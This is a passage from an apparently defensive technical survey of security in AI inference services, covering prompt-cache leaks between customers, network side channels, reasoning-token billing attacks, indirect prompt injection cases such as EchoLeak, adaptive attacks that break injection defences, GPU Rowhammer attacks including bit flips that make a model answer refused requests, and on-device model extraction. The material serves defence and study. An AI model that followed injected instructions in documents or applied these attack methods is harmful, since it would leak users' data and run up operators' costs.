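By late 2025, several large providers kept their customers' caches separate. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the two-account test on three of them and found no sharing when he called them directly. He then sent the same requests through OpenRouter, a relay that gives customers one interface to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own key to log in to each provider, so all OpenRouter customers appear to the provider as a single customer.

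| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter's key | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, detected by timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing after inviting it to look.

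*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the leak was still there the following summer. The test didn't need timings, because many providers report the number of cached input tokens in each reply. One account sends a long random text, a second account sends the same text, the first repeats it, and the second sends something unrelated. Counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 mean that the second account's request used the cache entry stored by the first. Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, 12 showed sharing between accounts, and these carried about a third of the traffic in the sample. One model passed, the results for 11 were unclear, and four were not tested.

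Five open-source relay programs behaved the same way when two customers shared one provider key, and none separated customers by default. A relay can't easily give each customer a separate organisation or workspace. OpenAI separates caches by organisation but doesn't let users create extra organisations themselves, and Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces for users who call it directly.

Sun and colleagues also recovered unknown text through an unmodified relay, though under very favourable conditions. The target was eight words, each drawn from four known options, and they got all eight right with 258 requests, including the control runs. They estimate that choosing from a dictionary of 2,048 words at each step would take 98,370 requests. Routes through the relay often change before that many can be sent. They found no production service on which an attacker could reliably read arbitrary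 prompts. For now, the practical risk is that someone could confirm a guess, such as whether a leaked system prompt is real.

### What separate caches cost

A separate cache for each customer stops the leak but prevents the service from reusing computation on text that many customers have in common. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends on how much text is repeated between users rather than by the same user. In one collection of prompts, 63% of the text could be reused between users and none within a single user's requests. In a set of long chats, reuse within a user was three times as common as reuse between users.

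Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to get some of the speed back. It treats each new piece of cached text as private until a detector clears it for sharing. Simple rules catch data such as phone and card numbers, a small model checks the rest, and a large model decides the doubtful cases. If a shared piece attracts suspicious probes, SafeKV makes it private again. Compared with fully separate caches, it cut the extra delay by up to 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests. Zhou and colleagues put its average success rate against timing attacks at more than 94%. The detector is the weak point because it can recognize a card number but may treat a line of unreleased part names as harmless.

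A simpler design is to share only public text. Coding assistants such as Claude Code put thousands of tokens of public instructions before the user's input, so a service can share those instructions and add a secret customer label before the private text begins. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of caching, and Sun and colleagues calculate that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Labelling everything would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. These figures come from simulations and replayed requests, but this design looks better than SafeKV for any service that knows which of its text is public. The vLLM engine already accepts such labels, but none of the providers that Sun and colleagues measured offers API customers an enforced version.

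Providers could also hide the signal by delaying cached replies until their timing matches that of uncached ones. This would still save computing time, but customers would lose the faster replies. *Mirage* (2026), another proposed defence, assumes that attackers can time the whole response as it arrives. If they can, the delay would have to cover more than the first token.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

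Someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of an office's Wi-Fi, can learn something about a chat service's answers without an account. Chat services usually stream an answer token by token. Encryption hides the characters in each packet, but the packet's size still reveals how many there are. If the assistant answers "The bracket is cracked" in four tokens, an observer sees lengths of 3, 8, 3 and 8, counting the spaces.

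Many sentences can fit the same sequence of token lengths, but assistants' predictable phrasing makes the right one easier to guess. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn these sequences back into text. According to Zhou and colleagues, it reconstructed 29% of the responses in traffic from commercial assistants and identified the topic of 55%. The attack depended on services sending one token per packet, so a provider can block it by padding the packets or sending several tokens together.

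An observer can still infer the topic of a conversation without recovering any words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, trained a classifier to use the sizes and timing of packets to recognise questions about money laundering among unrelated ones. They tested 28 models from major providers. For many of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. In a million conversations, 100 would be about money laundering, and the observer would correctly flag between 5 and 20 of them. A government could use this method to draw up a list of suspects.

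OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding text of random length to their streamed replies. Padding every packet to the same size would hide token lengths completely, but an observer could still count the packets and time the gaps between them. McDonald and Bar Or also tried sending tokens in groups and injecting dummy packets. Each measure made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Sending the whole answer at once would hide everything except its total length and the time it took, but users would have to wait.

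### Running up someone else's bill

A reasoning model writes out hidden intermediate steps before it answers, and the provider charges for those tokens as well as the visible ones. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this to increase the application operator's bill. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a document or web page that the application is likely to retrieve. The model works through the decoy and then answers the user's question correctly, so the user has no reason to complain. The paper reports slowdowns of up to 18 times on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and up to 46 times on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

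Suppose the factory's assistant normally spends 500 reasoning tokens and 100 answer tokens on a question, at $10 per million tokens. If the reasoning grows in line with the slowdown, the bill looks like this:

| | Reasoning tokens | Cost per question | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | $0.006 | $60 |
| 18 times | 9,000 | $0.091 | $910 |
| 46 times | 23,000 | $0.231 | $2,310 |

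These are the worst cases, and the attacker can't make every question retrieve the poisoned document. If one question in a hundred retrieves it, the 46-fold version raises the bill from $60 to about $82. The bill rises much more if the attacker gets the decoy into a document that the assistant reads every time.

The obvious defence is a limit on reasoning tokens. A limit of 2,000 would hold the cost of a poisoned question to $0.021, or three and a half times normal, but it would also cut short some legitimate questions that need more reasoning. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in any one service, so it remains possible wherever a reasoning model reads outside text and someone pays by the token. Resource exhaustion is easier to control when attackers send the requests from their own accounts, which the provider can charge or block, than in OverThink, where the requests come from honest users.

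### Testing which model answered

A customer may also want to check which model a provider is serving. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models were really serving those models. Anyone can download the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. They couldn't simply compare individual answers, because a language model's output is partly random and the same model can answer the same question differently.

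A two-sample test compares the whole distribution of the service's answers with that of the reference answers. It averages the similarity between answers over three kinds of pair: two reference answers, two answers from the service, and one of each. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third. It is zero, apart from sampling error, when both sets of answers come from the same model.

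For example, the real model might answer a prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. A pair of answers scores 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The probability of agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two answers from the real model, 0.5 for two from the service, and 0.5 for one from each. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To judge whether a measured discrepancy could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random many times and count how often a split gives a discrepancy at least as large.

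Gao and colleagues used a slightly richer measure of similarity between strings. Zhou and colleagues report that the test detected a typical distortion 77.4% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. In mid-2024 the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints (each one a particular model at a particular provider) run by nine companies, and 11 did not match Meta's weights. A provider may have quantised the model to save memory or made a mistake in its settings, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, but it does mean that customers weren't getting the published model.

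A provider can make cheating much harder to detect by using the wrong model for only some requests. If the service in the example did so for one request in ten, it would answer "yes" 77% of the time and the discrepancy would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018. In a 2025 study of deliberate substitution, Cai and colleagues found that tests based on answers alone need many queries. Ordinary numerical differences between machines can distort the results of tests based on the model's probabilities, and providers restricted access to those probabilities after the extraction attacks.

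A closed model has no public weights to compare with, so a customer can only check whether the service has changed since the last test. The customer can't use the test to check the bill either. Zhou and colleagues note that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one. Providers could publish cryptographic fingerprints of those hidden tokens, and one such scheme, CoIn, detected up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the token count. But the provider has to agree to run it, as with hardware attestation.

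### Instructions hidden in data

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases long ago. A well-written application sends the database a fixed command and passes the user's text separately, so the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. Training can make it more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a sentence in a delivery note, but does not guarantee that it will.

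An attacker can manipulate an assistant without having an account, by placing text where the assistant will read it. A chatbot that can only talk will give a wrong answer, but an assistant with tools can send messages, change records or pass on private files using the user's permissions. In an early test, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an assistant built on GPT-4, a model now long out of date, carried out the attacker's instructions in 24% of cases. Documents in a search collection can do harm even if they contain no instructions. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, adding five false texts per target question to a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

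In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot something related, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential files, follow instructions in the email, and place confidential data in a link that the employee's software opened without a click. The attack was possible because Copilot put an outsider's text in the same context as confidential data and had a way to send data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

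### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Most defences aim either to make the model better at ignoring injected text or to catch that text before it reaches the model. Some add warnings to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some use a second model as a filter. Developers usually test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, and many do well in these tests.

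Defences against indirect prompt injection do much worse when the attacker knows about them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences with an attack designed for each. All eight failed, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time. Unlike customers of a closed service, the attackers had the weights of the small open models they targeted, so they could calculate which changes to the injected text would help most.

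In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its own rules. They used calculations on the weights, but also reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, methods that can work from a model's responses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for most of them. A vendor who reads that a filter stops 99% of attacks should ask whether anyone who understood the filter tried to get past it.

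The alternative is to assume that the injection will sometimes succeed and to limit what the assistant can do afterwards. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. Suppose the shift supervisor asks the assistant to find the supplier's address in a delivery note and email the reject count there. The first model sees the request but not the note, and writes a short program to read the note, extract the address, look up the count and send the email. The second model reads the note and returns the address, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, so text in the note cannot add a step to it.

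The note can still contain a false address, so CaMeL records where every piece of data came from and checks each action against rules people wrote in advance. If a rule allows production figures to go only to approved addresses, the software blocks the email or asks the supervisor. Ordinary code performs these checks, so better wording doesn't help an attacker get past them.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks such as handling email and booking travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant. It works less well when the assistant has to read something before it can know what to do. For example, CaMeL can't turn a reasonable request such as "Do whatever the supplier asks in this note" into a program without letting the supplier choose the steps. Someone also has to write and maintain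 the rules, and if they are too strict, the supervisor will get so many approval requests that he may start granting them without reading them. CaMeL also doesn't protect against false information. If a supplier falsely writes in the delivery note that a batch passed inspection, the assistant's summary for the supervisor will probably repeat the claim.

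## Experiments on shared GPUs and confidential computing

The attacks on caches, prompts and bills all go through a service's interface. Someone who can run their own programs on the provider's GPU can also attack through the hardware. A small model rarely uses a GPU's full capacity, so providers often rent one GPU to several customers. With time-slicing, the customers' programs take turns, often for a quarter of a second each, and their data can stay in the GPU's memory between turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead gives each customer a fixed share of the processor and memory. A customer can also rent a whole GPU.

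On a shared GPU, the driver and the hardware should stop each program from reading or changing another's data. Flaws in the GPU itself or in the container software around it can break this separation.

### Data left in GPU memory

Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination left one program's data where the next could read it. Each part of a GPU has a small, fast scratchpad called local memory, which these GPUs didn't clear between programs. An attacker on the same machine could run a program that copied the scratchpad's contents before writing anything to it.

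On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a language model with seven billion parameters leaked about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct its answers. The leaked data included the hidden vector that enters the last layer, and because the model was public, the attacker could calculate the token scores from that vector. The flaw didn't affect the NVIDIA cards that most data centres use. Apple and Imagination fixed some products in late 2023, before the researchers published the flaw. AMD's fix came later, as a mode that an administrator had to switch on.

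A neighbour's program can still leak information through its timing after the memory is cleared. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack called Leaky DNN, in which the attacker measured delays as a time-sliced GPU switched between customers and used them to infer the structure and layer sizes of another customer's model. A rival could use this to learn how the factory's detector is built, but would still have to train a copy.

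### How Rowhammer changes a neighbour's memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data they have no permission to access. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading a cell means opening its whole row, which drains a little charge from nearby rows. This normally does no harm because the chip refreshes every row many times a second. But if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

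Researchers have known since 2014 that repeatedly accessing rows of ordinary computer memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an attack called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory.

The most fragile bit in the experiments flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh period. The chip defends against this by tracking rows that a program opens often and refreshing their neighbours early. On the A6000, it could track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip that can have one row open at a time). An attack therefore had to use at least 17 rows, most of them decoys, so that the chip would not track the important one.

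Opening the decoy rows takes time. A simple program managed about 100,000 openings per refresh period, or fewer than 6,000 for each of 17 rows, which was too few. By running many threads in parallel, the team got close to 500,000. They could then open each row in a 24-row pattern about 16,000 times, comfortably above the minimum.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*, and its value is

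±2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

For 0.5, *E* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *F* is 0. Flipping the first bit of *E* gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, and for nearly all of these the top exponent bit is 0. In FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, and the result outweighs everything else the layer computes. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits that many language models use, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, no flip can move a weight by more than 128 of its 256 steps, so one bad weight does less damage to a quantised model.

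The GPUHammer team searched four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3). Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. The worst result was for ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among its 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit the fraction bits and reduced accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

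To target a bit flip, the attacker frees a block of memory containing a weak bit just before the victim loads a model. The memory manager, a common one in machine learning, reuses freed memory immediately, so it assigns that block to the victim. Not every placement hit an important weight, but with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough on average to reduce a model's accuracy by more than 99%. The attack failed on 32-bit models because none of the eight weak bits lined up with a weight's top exponent bit.

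Someone would notice within minutes if the factory's detector failed this badly, but a subtler change could go unnoticed for much longer. Li, Meng and colleagues showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) that flipping one well-chosen bit can plant a backdoor, and *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues) needed at most 25 flips to make a language model answer requests it had been trained to refuse. But the attacker has to know the weights and flip particular bits, which is difficult with only eight weak bits available.

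### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks on a GPU's page tables, which are a more valuable target than a model. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. If a bit flip changes the location in one entry, the program's next access through that entry goes to the wrong place. The attacker arranges for that place to be another page table, which they can then edit to reach any memory on the card. An entry can also point to the main computer's memory, so the attacker may be able to read and change that too.

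The usual barrier is the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach. The attacks in two of the papers, GDDRHammer and GeForge, required it to be switched off, which is common on computers running Ubuntu. The attack in the third, GPUBreach, worked with it on. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the IOMMU has to let the GPU reach some buffers belonging to the GPU's driver, and that the driver trusts the data in them. By changing that data, the attacker triggered memory-safety bugs in the driver and gained a root shell, which gives full control of the operating system.

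| Attack | Bit flips reported | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 8 on an RTX A6000 | Ruined the accuracy of a model | Makes no difference |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 94.8 per bank on an RTX A6000 | Access to all the computer's memory | Off |
| GeForge (2026) | 1,171 on an RTX 3060, 202 on an RTX A6000 | Root access | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 per bank on an RTX A6000 | Root shell | On |

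All four needed GDDR6 memory, error correction switched off, and the attacker's own code running on the GPU. The GeForge counts, from Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), are totals and shouldn't be compared directly with the counts per bank. Reports of GDDRHammer also differ; TechRadar gives an average of 129 flips per bank.

Renting out whole GPUs isn't a complete defence, because an attacker must share a card to corrupt another customer's model but not to take over the machine. The attacker's gain depends on how the provider has set up the machine. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually already has root access inside it, and a working IOMMU should confine the GPU to that virtual machine. The risk is greater where many users run jobs under one operating system, as on a university cluster, because one job could take over all the others.

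### Error correction and its limits

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA told customers to turn on error correction, as SecurityWeek reported in July 2025. The hardware then stores extra check bits with the data, which allow it to correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Storing each bit four times works the same way but takes far more space. A 0 is stored as 0000. If one bit flips, the result, 0001, is closest to 0000, so the hardware can correct it. If two bits flip, 0011 is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, 0111 is closest to 1111, so the hardware changes it to 1111, which is wrong.

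Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped all four attacks, because they rarely flipped two bits in the same block. On the A6000, it used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which gives providers a commercial reason to leave it off.

In August 2026 the same team at the University of Toronto got past it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier attacks had wasted effort by opening decoy rows about as often as the rows used to flip bits, and that the chip's own defence acted only about once in every 72 refresh commands. The team's new pattern mostly opens the row used to flip bits, then switches to decoys alone just before each refresh that might trigger the defence. It can open one row up to 110,000 times per refresh period, about nine times the number needed to flip the weakest bits.

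With error correction off, four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. Taking over a computer through the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours using the GPUHammer pattern, most of which was spent finding a suitable bit.

The team then turned error correction on and attacked four banks of the A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that the hardware could detect but not correct, and one triple flip that it wrongly corrected without any warning. They found two ways to use these for a takeover:

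- The triple flip gave them root access even with the IOMMU on, because nothing crashed.
- A detected error shuts down every program on the card, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Attack code that was already running could use the corrupted data to gain root access in under one millisecond, provided that the IOMMU was off.

Both took about four days of preparation on a card that only the attacker was using. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover on all four cards with error correction on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that had left error correction off and did not let customers turn it on.

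An attacker who only wants to disrupt service has an easier task. On the A6000, the team caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stops every job until someone resets the card. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is out of action for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which the team caused in less than 18 hours, the card also reports a failure that qualifies it for warranty replacement.

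NVIDIA now recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among research institutions and has summarised NVIDIA's August notice. NVIDIA also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to use data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update can't fully fix the problem. The cloud companies have said less publicly. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that the Toronto team warned Google, Microsoft and Amazon about GPUBreach, and that Google paid a bug bounty for it. No public report describes a criminal using Rowhammer on a GPU, but the Toronto team plans to release the GPUThor code on 15 November 2026.

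Most large models run on GPUs with a different kind of memory, HBM, which sits in stacks beside the processor in the same package. Nobody has published a successful Rowhammer attack on one of these GPUs. The Toronto team found no flips on an A100 in 2025 or on an A30 in 2026, and NVIDIA reported none on cards with HBM2e. But laboratory tests on bare HBM2 chips have produced flips after about 20,000 row openings, not many more than GDDR6 needs. The GPUs may have a better defence, or built-in error correction may be hiding single flips.

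It is also unclear whether newer cards with GDDR6 are vulnerable. GPUThor caused no bit flips on NVIDIA's Ada generation, but TechSpot reports that GDDRHammer affects it. For now, the factory's vendor would be safer with a data-centre GPU than with a cheaper workstation card, especially if the card is shared.

### What a confidential GPU does

None of these defences protects a customer from the provider, whose administrators can usually read the factory's frames from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that hides code and data from the machine's operator.

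NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100, the first of its Hopper generation. The H100 depends on a second trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which runs the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU establish a shared secret key. The driver encrypts each prompt or block of weights before placing it in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way. The data is unencrypted inside the H100, but the hardware blocks outside requests to read it.

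Attestation lets the customer check that the machine really works like this. NVIDIA puts a private key into every GPU at the factory. The GPU uses this key to sign a list of fingerprints of its firmware and settings, along with a random number from the customer that prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificate and compares the fingerprints with published values. The main processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The customer should release the key that unlocks their model or data only when both reports are correct.

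In this mode, the whole GPU belongs to one virtual machine, so other users can't corrupt its model by hammering the same memory. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues found in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) that the channels between the CPU and GPU can still leak some data.

Confidential computing slows ordinary use only slightly. In a benchmark on Hopper GPUs, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries and almost none for the largest model and longest texts. Several of them worked for Phala, which sells confidential computing, but the result is plausible because most of the extra work is encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU. A prompt of 5,000 tokens is about 20 kilobytes. If encryption limited transfers to 4 gigabytes a second, sending the prompt would take five microseconds. Loading the 140 gigabytes of a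 70-billion-parameter model would take 35 seconds, but this happens only when the service starts. An engine that keeps moving cached data between the GPU and main memory would slow down much more.

The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to offer confidential computing. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider also depends on the provider offering it.

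### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced one of the most thorough deployed designs, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it may send the request to servers built with Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts the request so that only certain servers can read it. It first checks each server's signed statement of the software it is running against a public log, and doesn't send the request if the software isn't listed.

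The log matters because attestation alone proves only that a server runs a particular program, and that program might record every request. Apple publishes the software listed in the log so that outside researchers can inspect it, and it offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and Apple designed them to delete the user's data after answering.

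Apple also planned for someone breaking into a server. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Apple photographs each server's components in detail before sealing it, and fits a switch that detects tampering. Users still have to trust Apple to build its chips honestly, since it designs the hardware that signs the statements.

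Few companies could copy all of this, because it depends on controlling both the phone and the server, as Apple does. The factory's vendor controls the software in its cameras, so it could at least program them to send frames only to cloud servers that provide valid attestation.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks demonstrated in late 2025 require the attacker to open the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and gives the attacker access to the signals passing through.

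| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX, and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems and undermined NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

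A team led from KU Leuven built Battering RAM, an attack that uses a circuit board to redirect memory requests. The board stays inactive while the computer starts up and checks its memory. Later, the attacker flips a switch, and the board redirects requests for protected memory to a location the attacker controls.

WireTap and TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, mostly observe memory traffic without altering it. These processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. An attacker who also controls the operating system can record the encrypted versions of known values and recognise them when they reappear.

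This is enough to steal an attestation key. To sign a message, the processor picks a secret random number *k* and combines it with its private key *d* and a fingerprint of the message, *z*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which anyone can see. An attacker who works out *k* from the memory traffic can calculate the private key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*

With toy values of *s* = 5, *k* = 4, *z* = 6 and *r* = 2, the key is (5 × 4 − 6)/2 = 7. The calculation for real signatures is the same, but it uses enormous numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime.

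With a stolen Intel key, the TEE.fail team could sign a false statement that an ordinary virtual machine was a protected one. The GPU's attestation wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so they could pair this statement with a genuine report from a GPU without having to break the GPU itself. A customer who checked both would then send their data to an unprotected machine.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their TEEs should withstand. However, many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the provider, who has physical access to the server. An attacker could also extract a key from a single server at home and use it to pose as a protected machine anywhere until Intel revoked the key. Customers therefore need other evidence that the machine is in a data centre with good physical security. A large cloud company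 can provide that more easily than a small reseller or a network of strangers' computers.

### Which attackers a GPU TEE stops

| Attacker | Does a GPU TEE stop them? |
|---|---|
| Another customer who wants to share the card | Yes, because one virtual machine has the whole GPU |
| Provider's staff working remotely | Mostly. They can't read the data directly, but can still see when it moves and how much, and can switch the machine off |
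| Someone who can open the server | No, if they can fit an interposer to its main memory |
| Remote user of the model | No. Their queries reach the model as usual |
| Supplier of a tampered model | No. Attestation can identify the model file but not a backdoor in it |
| Author of a malicious document | No. The assistant reads the document inside the protected area |

Putting a whole model service inside a TEE doesn't isolate its users from each other. If the serving engine shares one prompt cache among them, they can still time its replies for clues about each other's prompts.

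A confidential GPU makes most sense for the factory if the frames show unannounced products and the vendor rents from a large, well-guarded cloud. It would then protect the frames from a curious administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's stolen password, with little loss of speed. It does not protect the copies of the detector in the cameras on the factory wall.

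## Experiments on edge devices in an attacker's hands

The factory's vendor can keep its cloud servers behind locked doors, but a rival can buy one of its cameras, open it at home, and buy another if it breaks. The camera must contain everything needed to run the detector, including any key that decrypts the weights. Researchers have copied models from similar devices by methods ranging from unpacking a file to recording a chip's radio signals for ten days.

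### Taking the file

A phone app arrives as a compressed package, and its model is often an ordinary file inside. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 173,905 Google Play apps and found 674 that contained code for TensorFlow Lite. They unpacked these with a free tool, searched for files in the TensorFlow Lite format, and found 244 models. The format is public, so anyone can read the layers and weights from such a file without a phone, password or special equipment.

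Encrypting the model file stops someone who has only the app package from reading the weights, but the app has to decrypt the model before the runtime can use it. A phone's owner with administrator rights can then copy the weights out of the app's memory.

Obfuscation leaves the file readable but confusing, for instance by renaming layers and adding ones that do nothing. It fails for much the same reason. The runtime still has to receive the right numbers, or the app will give wrong answers. *DynaMO* (2024) describes a tool that monitors what the runtime computes as the app runs. On obfuscated models, the tool recovered 98.76% of the weights and distinguished real layers from decoys with 99.89% accuracy.

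A vendor can also compile the model into machine code, so there is no separate model file. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) showed that an attacker can still identify the layers. Its classifier identified every operation in programs compiled with Glow, but made some mistakes on those compiled with TVM, such as confusing two kinds of addition.

### Why the weights make a model easier to fool

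A thief who only wants a free detector can stop there, but an attacker who wants cracked parts to pass inspection needs the gradient, which lists how much the model's score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. With the weights, the attacker can use ordinary training software to compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as long as a couple of inferences.

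Without the model's weights, the obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one input value at a time and measure how the score changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at 20 milliseconds per inference, one gradient takes about 50 minutes. An attack usually needs several gradients.

Knowing which way to change each pixel matters because tiny changes add up. Suppose that moving any one value from black to white would shift the score by 0.005, up for some pixels and down for others. Changing every value by a hundredth of that range, each in the direction that helps the attacker, shifts the score by about 7.5. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by only about 0.02, because they mostly cancel out.

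TensorFlow Lite can't calculate gradients, because it only runs models forwards. Earlier researchers therefore created their altered images using a similar model and hoped they would also fool the real one. Zhou, Gao and colleagues instead converted the phone models back into a trainable form in PyTorch, a common training framework, through an exchange format called ONNX. Existing converters worked on only 16 of the 244 models, mainly because the phone versions contain extra steps and layer types that PyTorch can't handle. The team's tool, REOM, removes or rewrites these, and it converted 92.6% of the models. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks using similar models, and changed the images a hundred times less.

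Hiding the weights wouldn't rule out such attacks, since the owner of a device can query it as often as they like. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2023 attack called GenDroid that succeeded 99.12% of the time with 77 queries and no access to the weights.

### Timing clues from inside the device

An attacker who can't read the weights, perhaps because the vendor keeps them in protected memory, can still learn about the model from how it runs. In a cache-timing attack, a malicious app shares a math library with the app that runs the model. The malicious app clears one of the library's functions from the processor's cache, waits, and times how long the function takes to load. A fast load means the other app used it during the wait, and the order in which that app uses functions reveals the model's layers.

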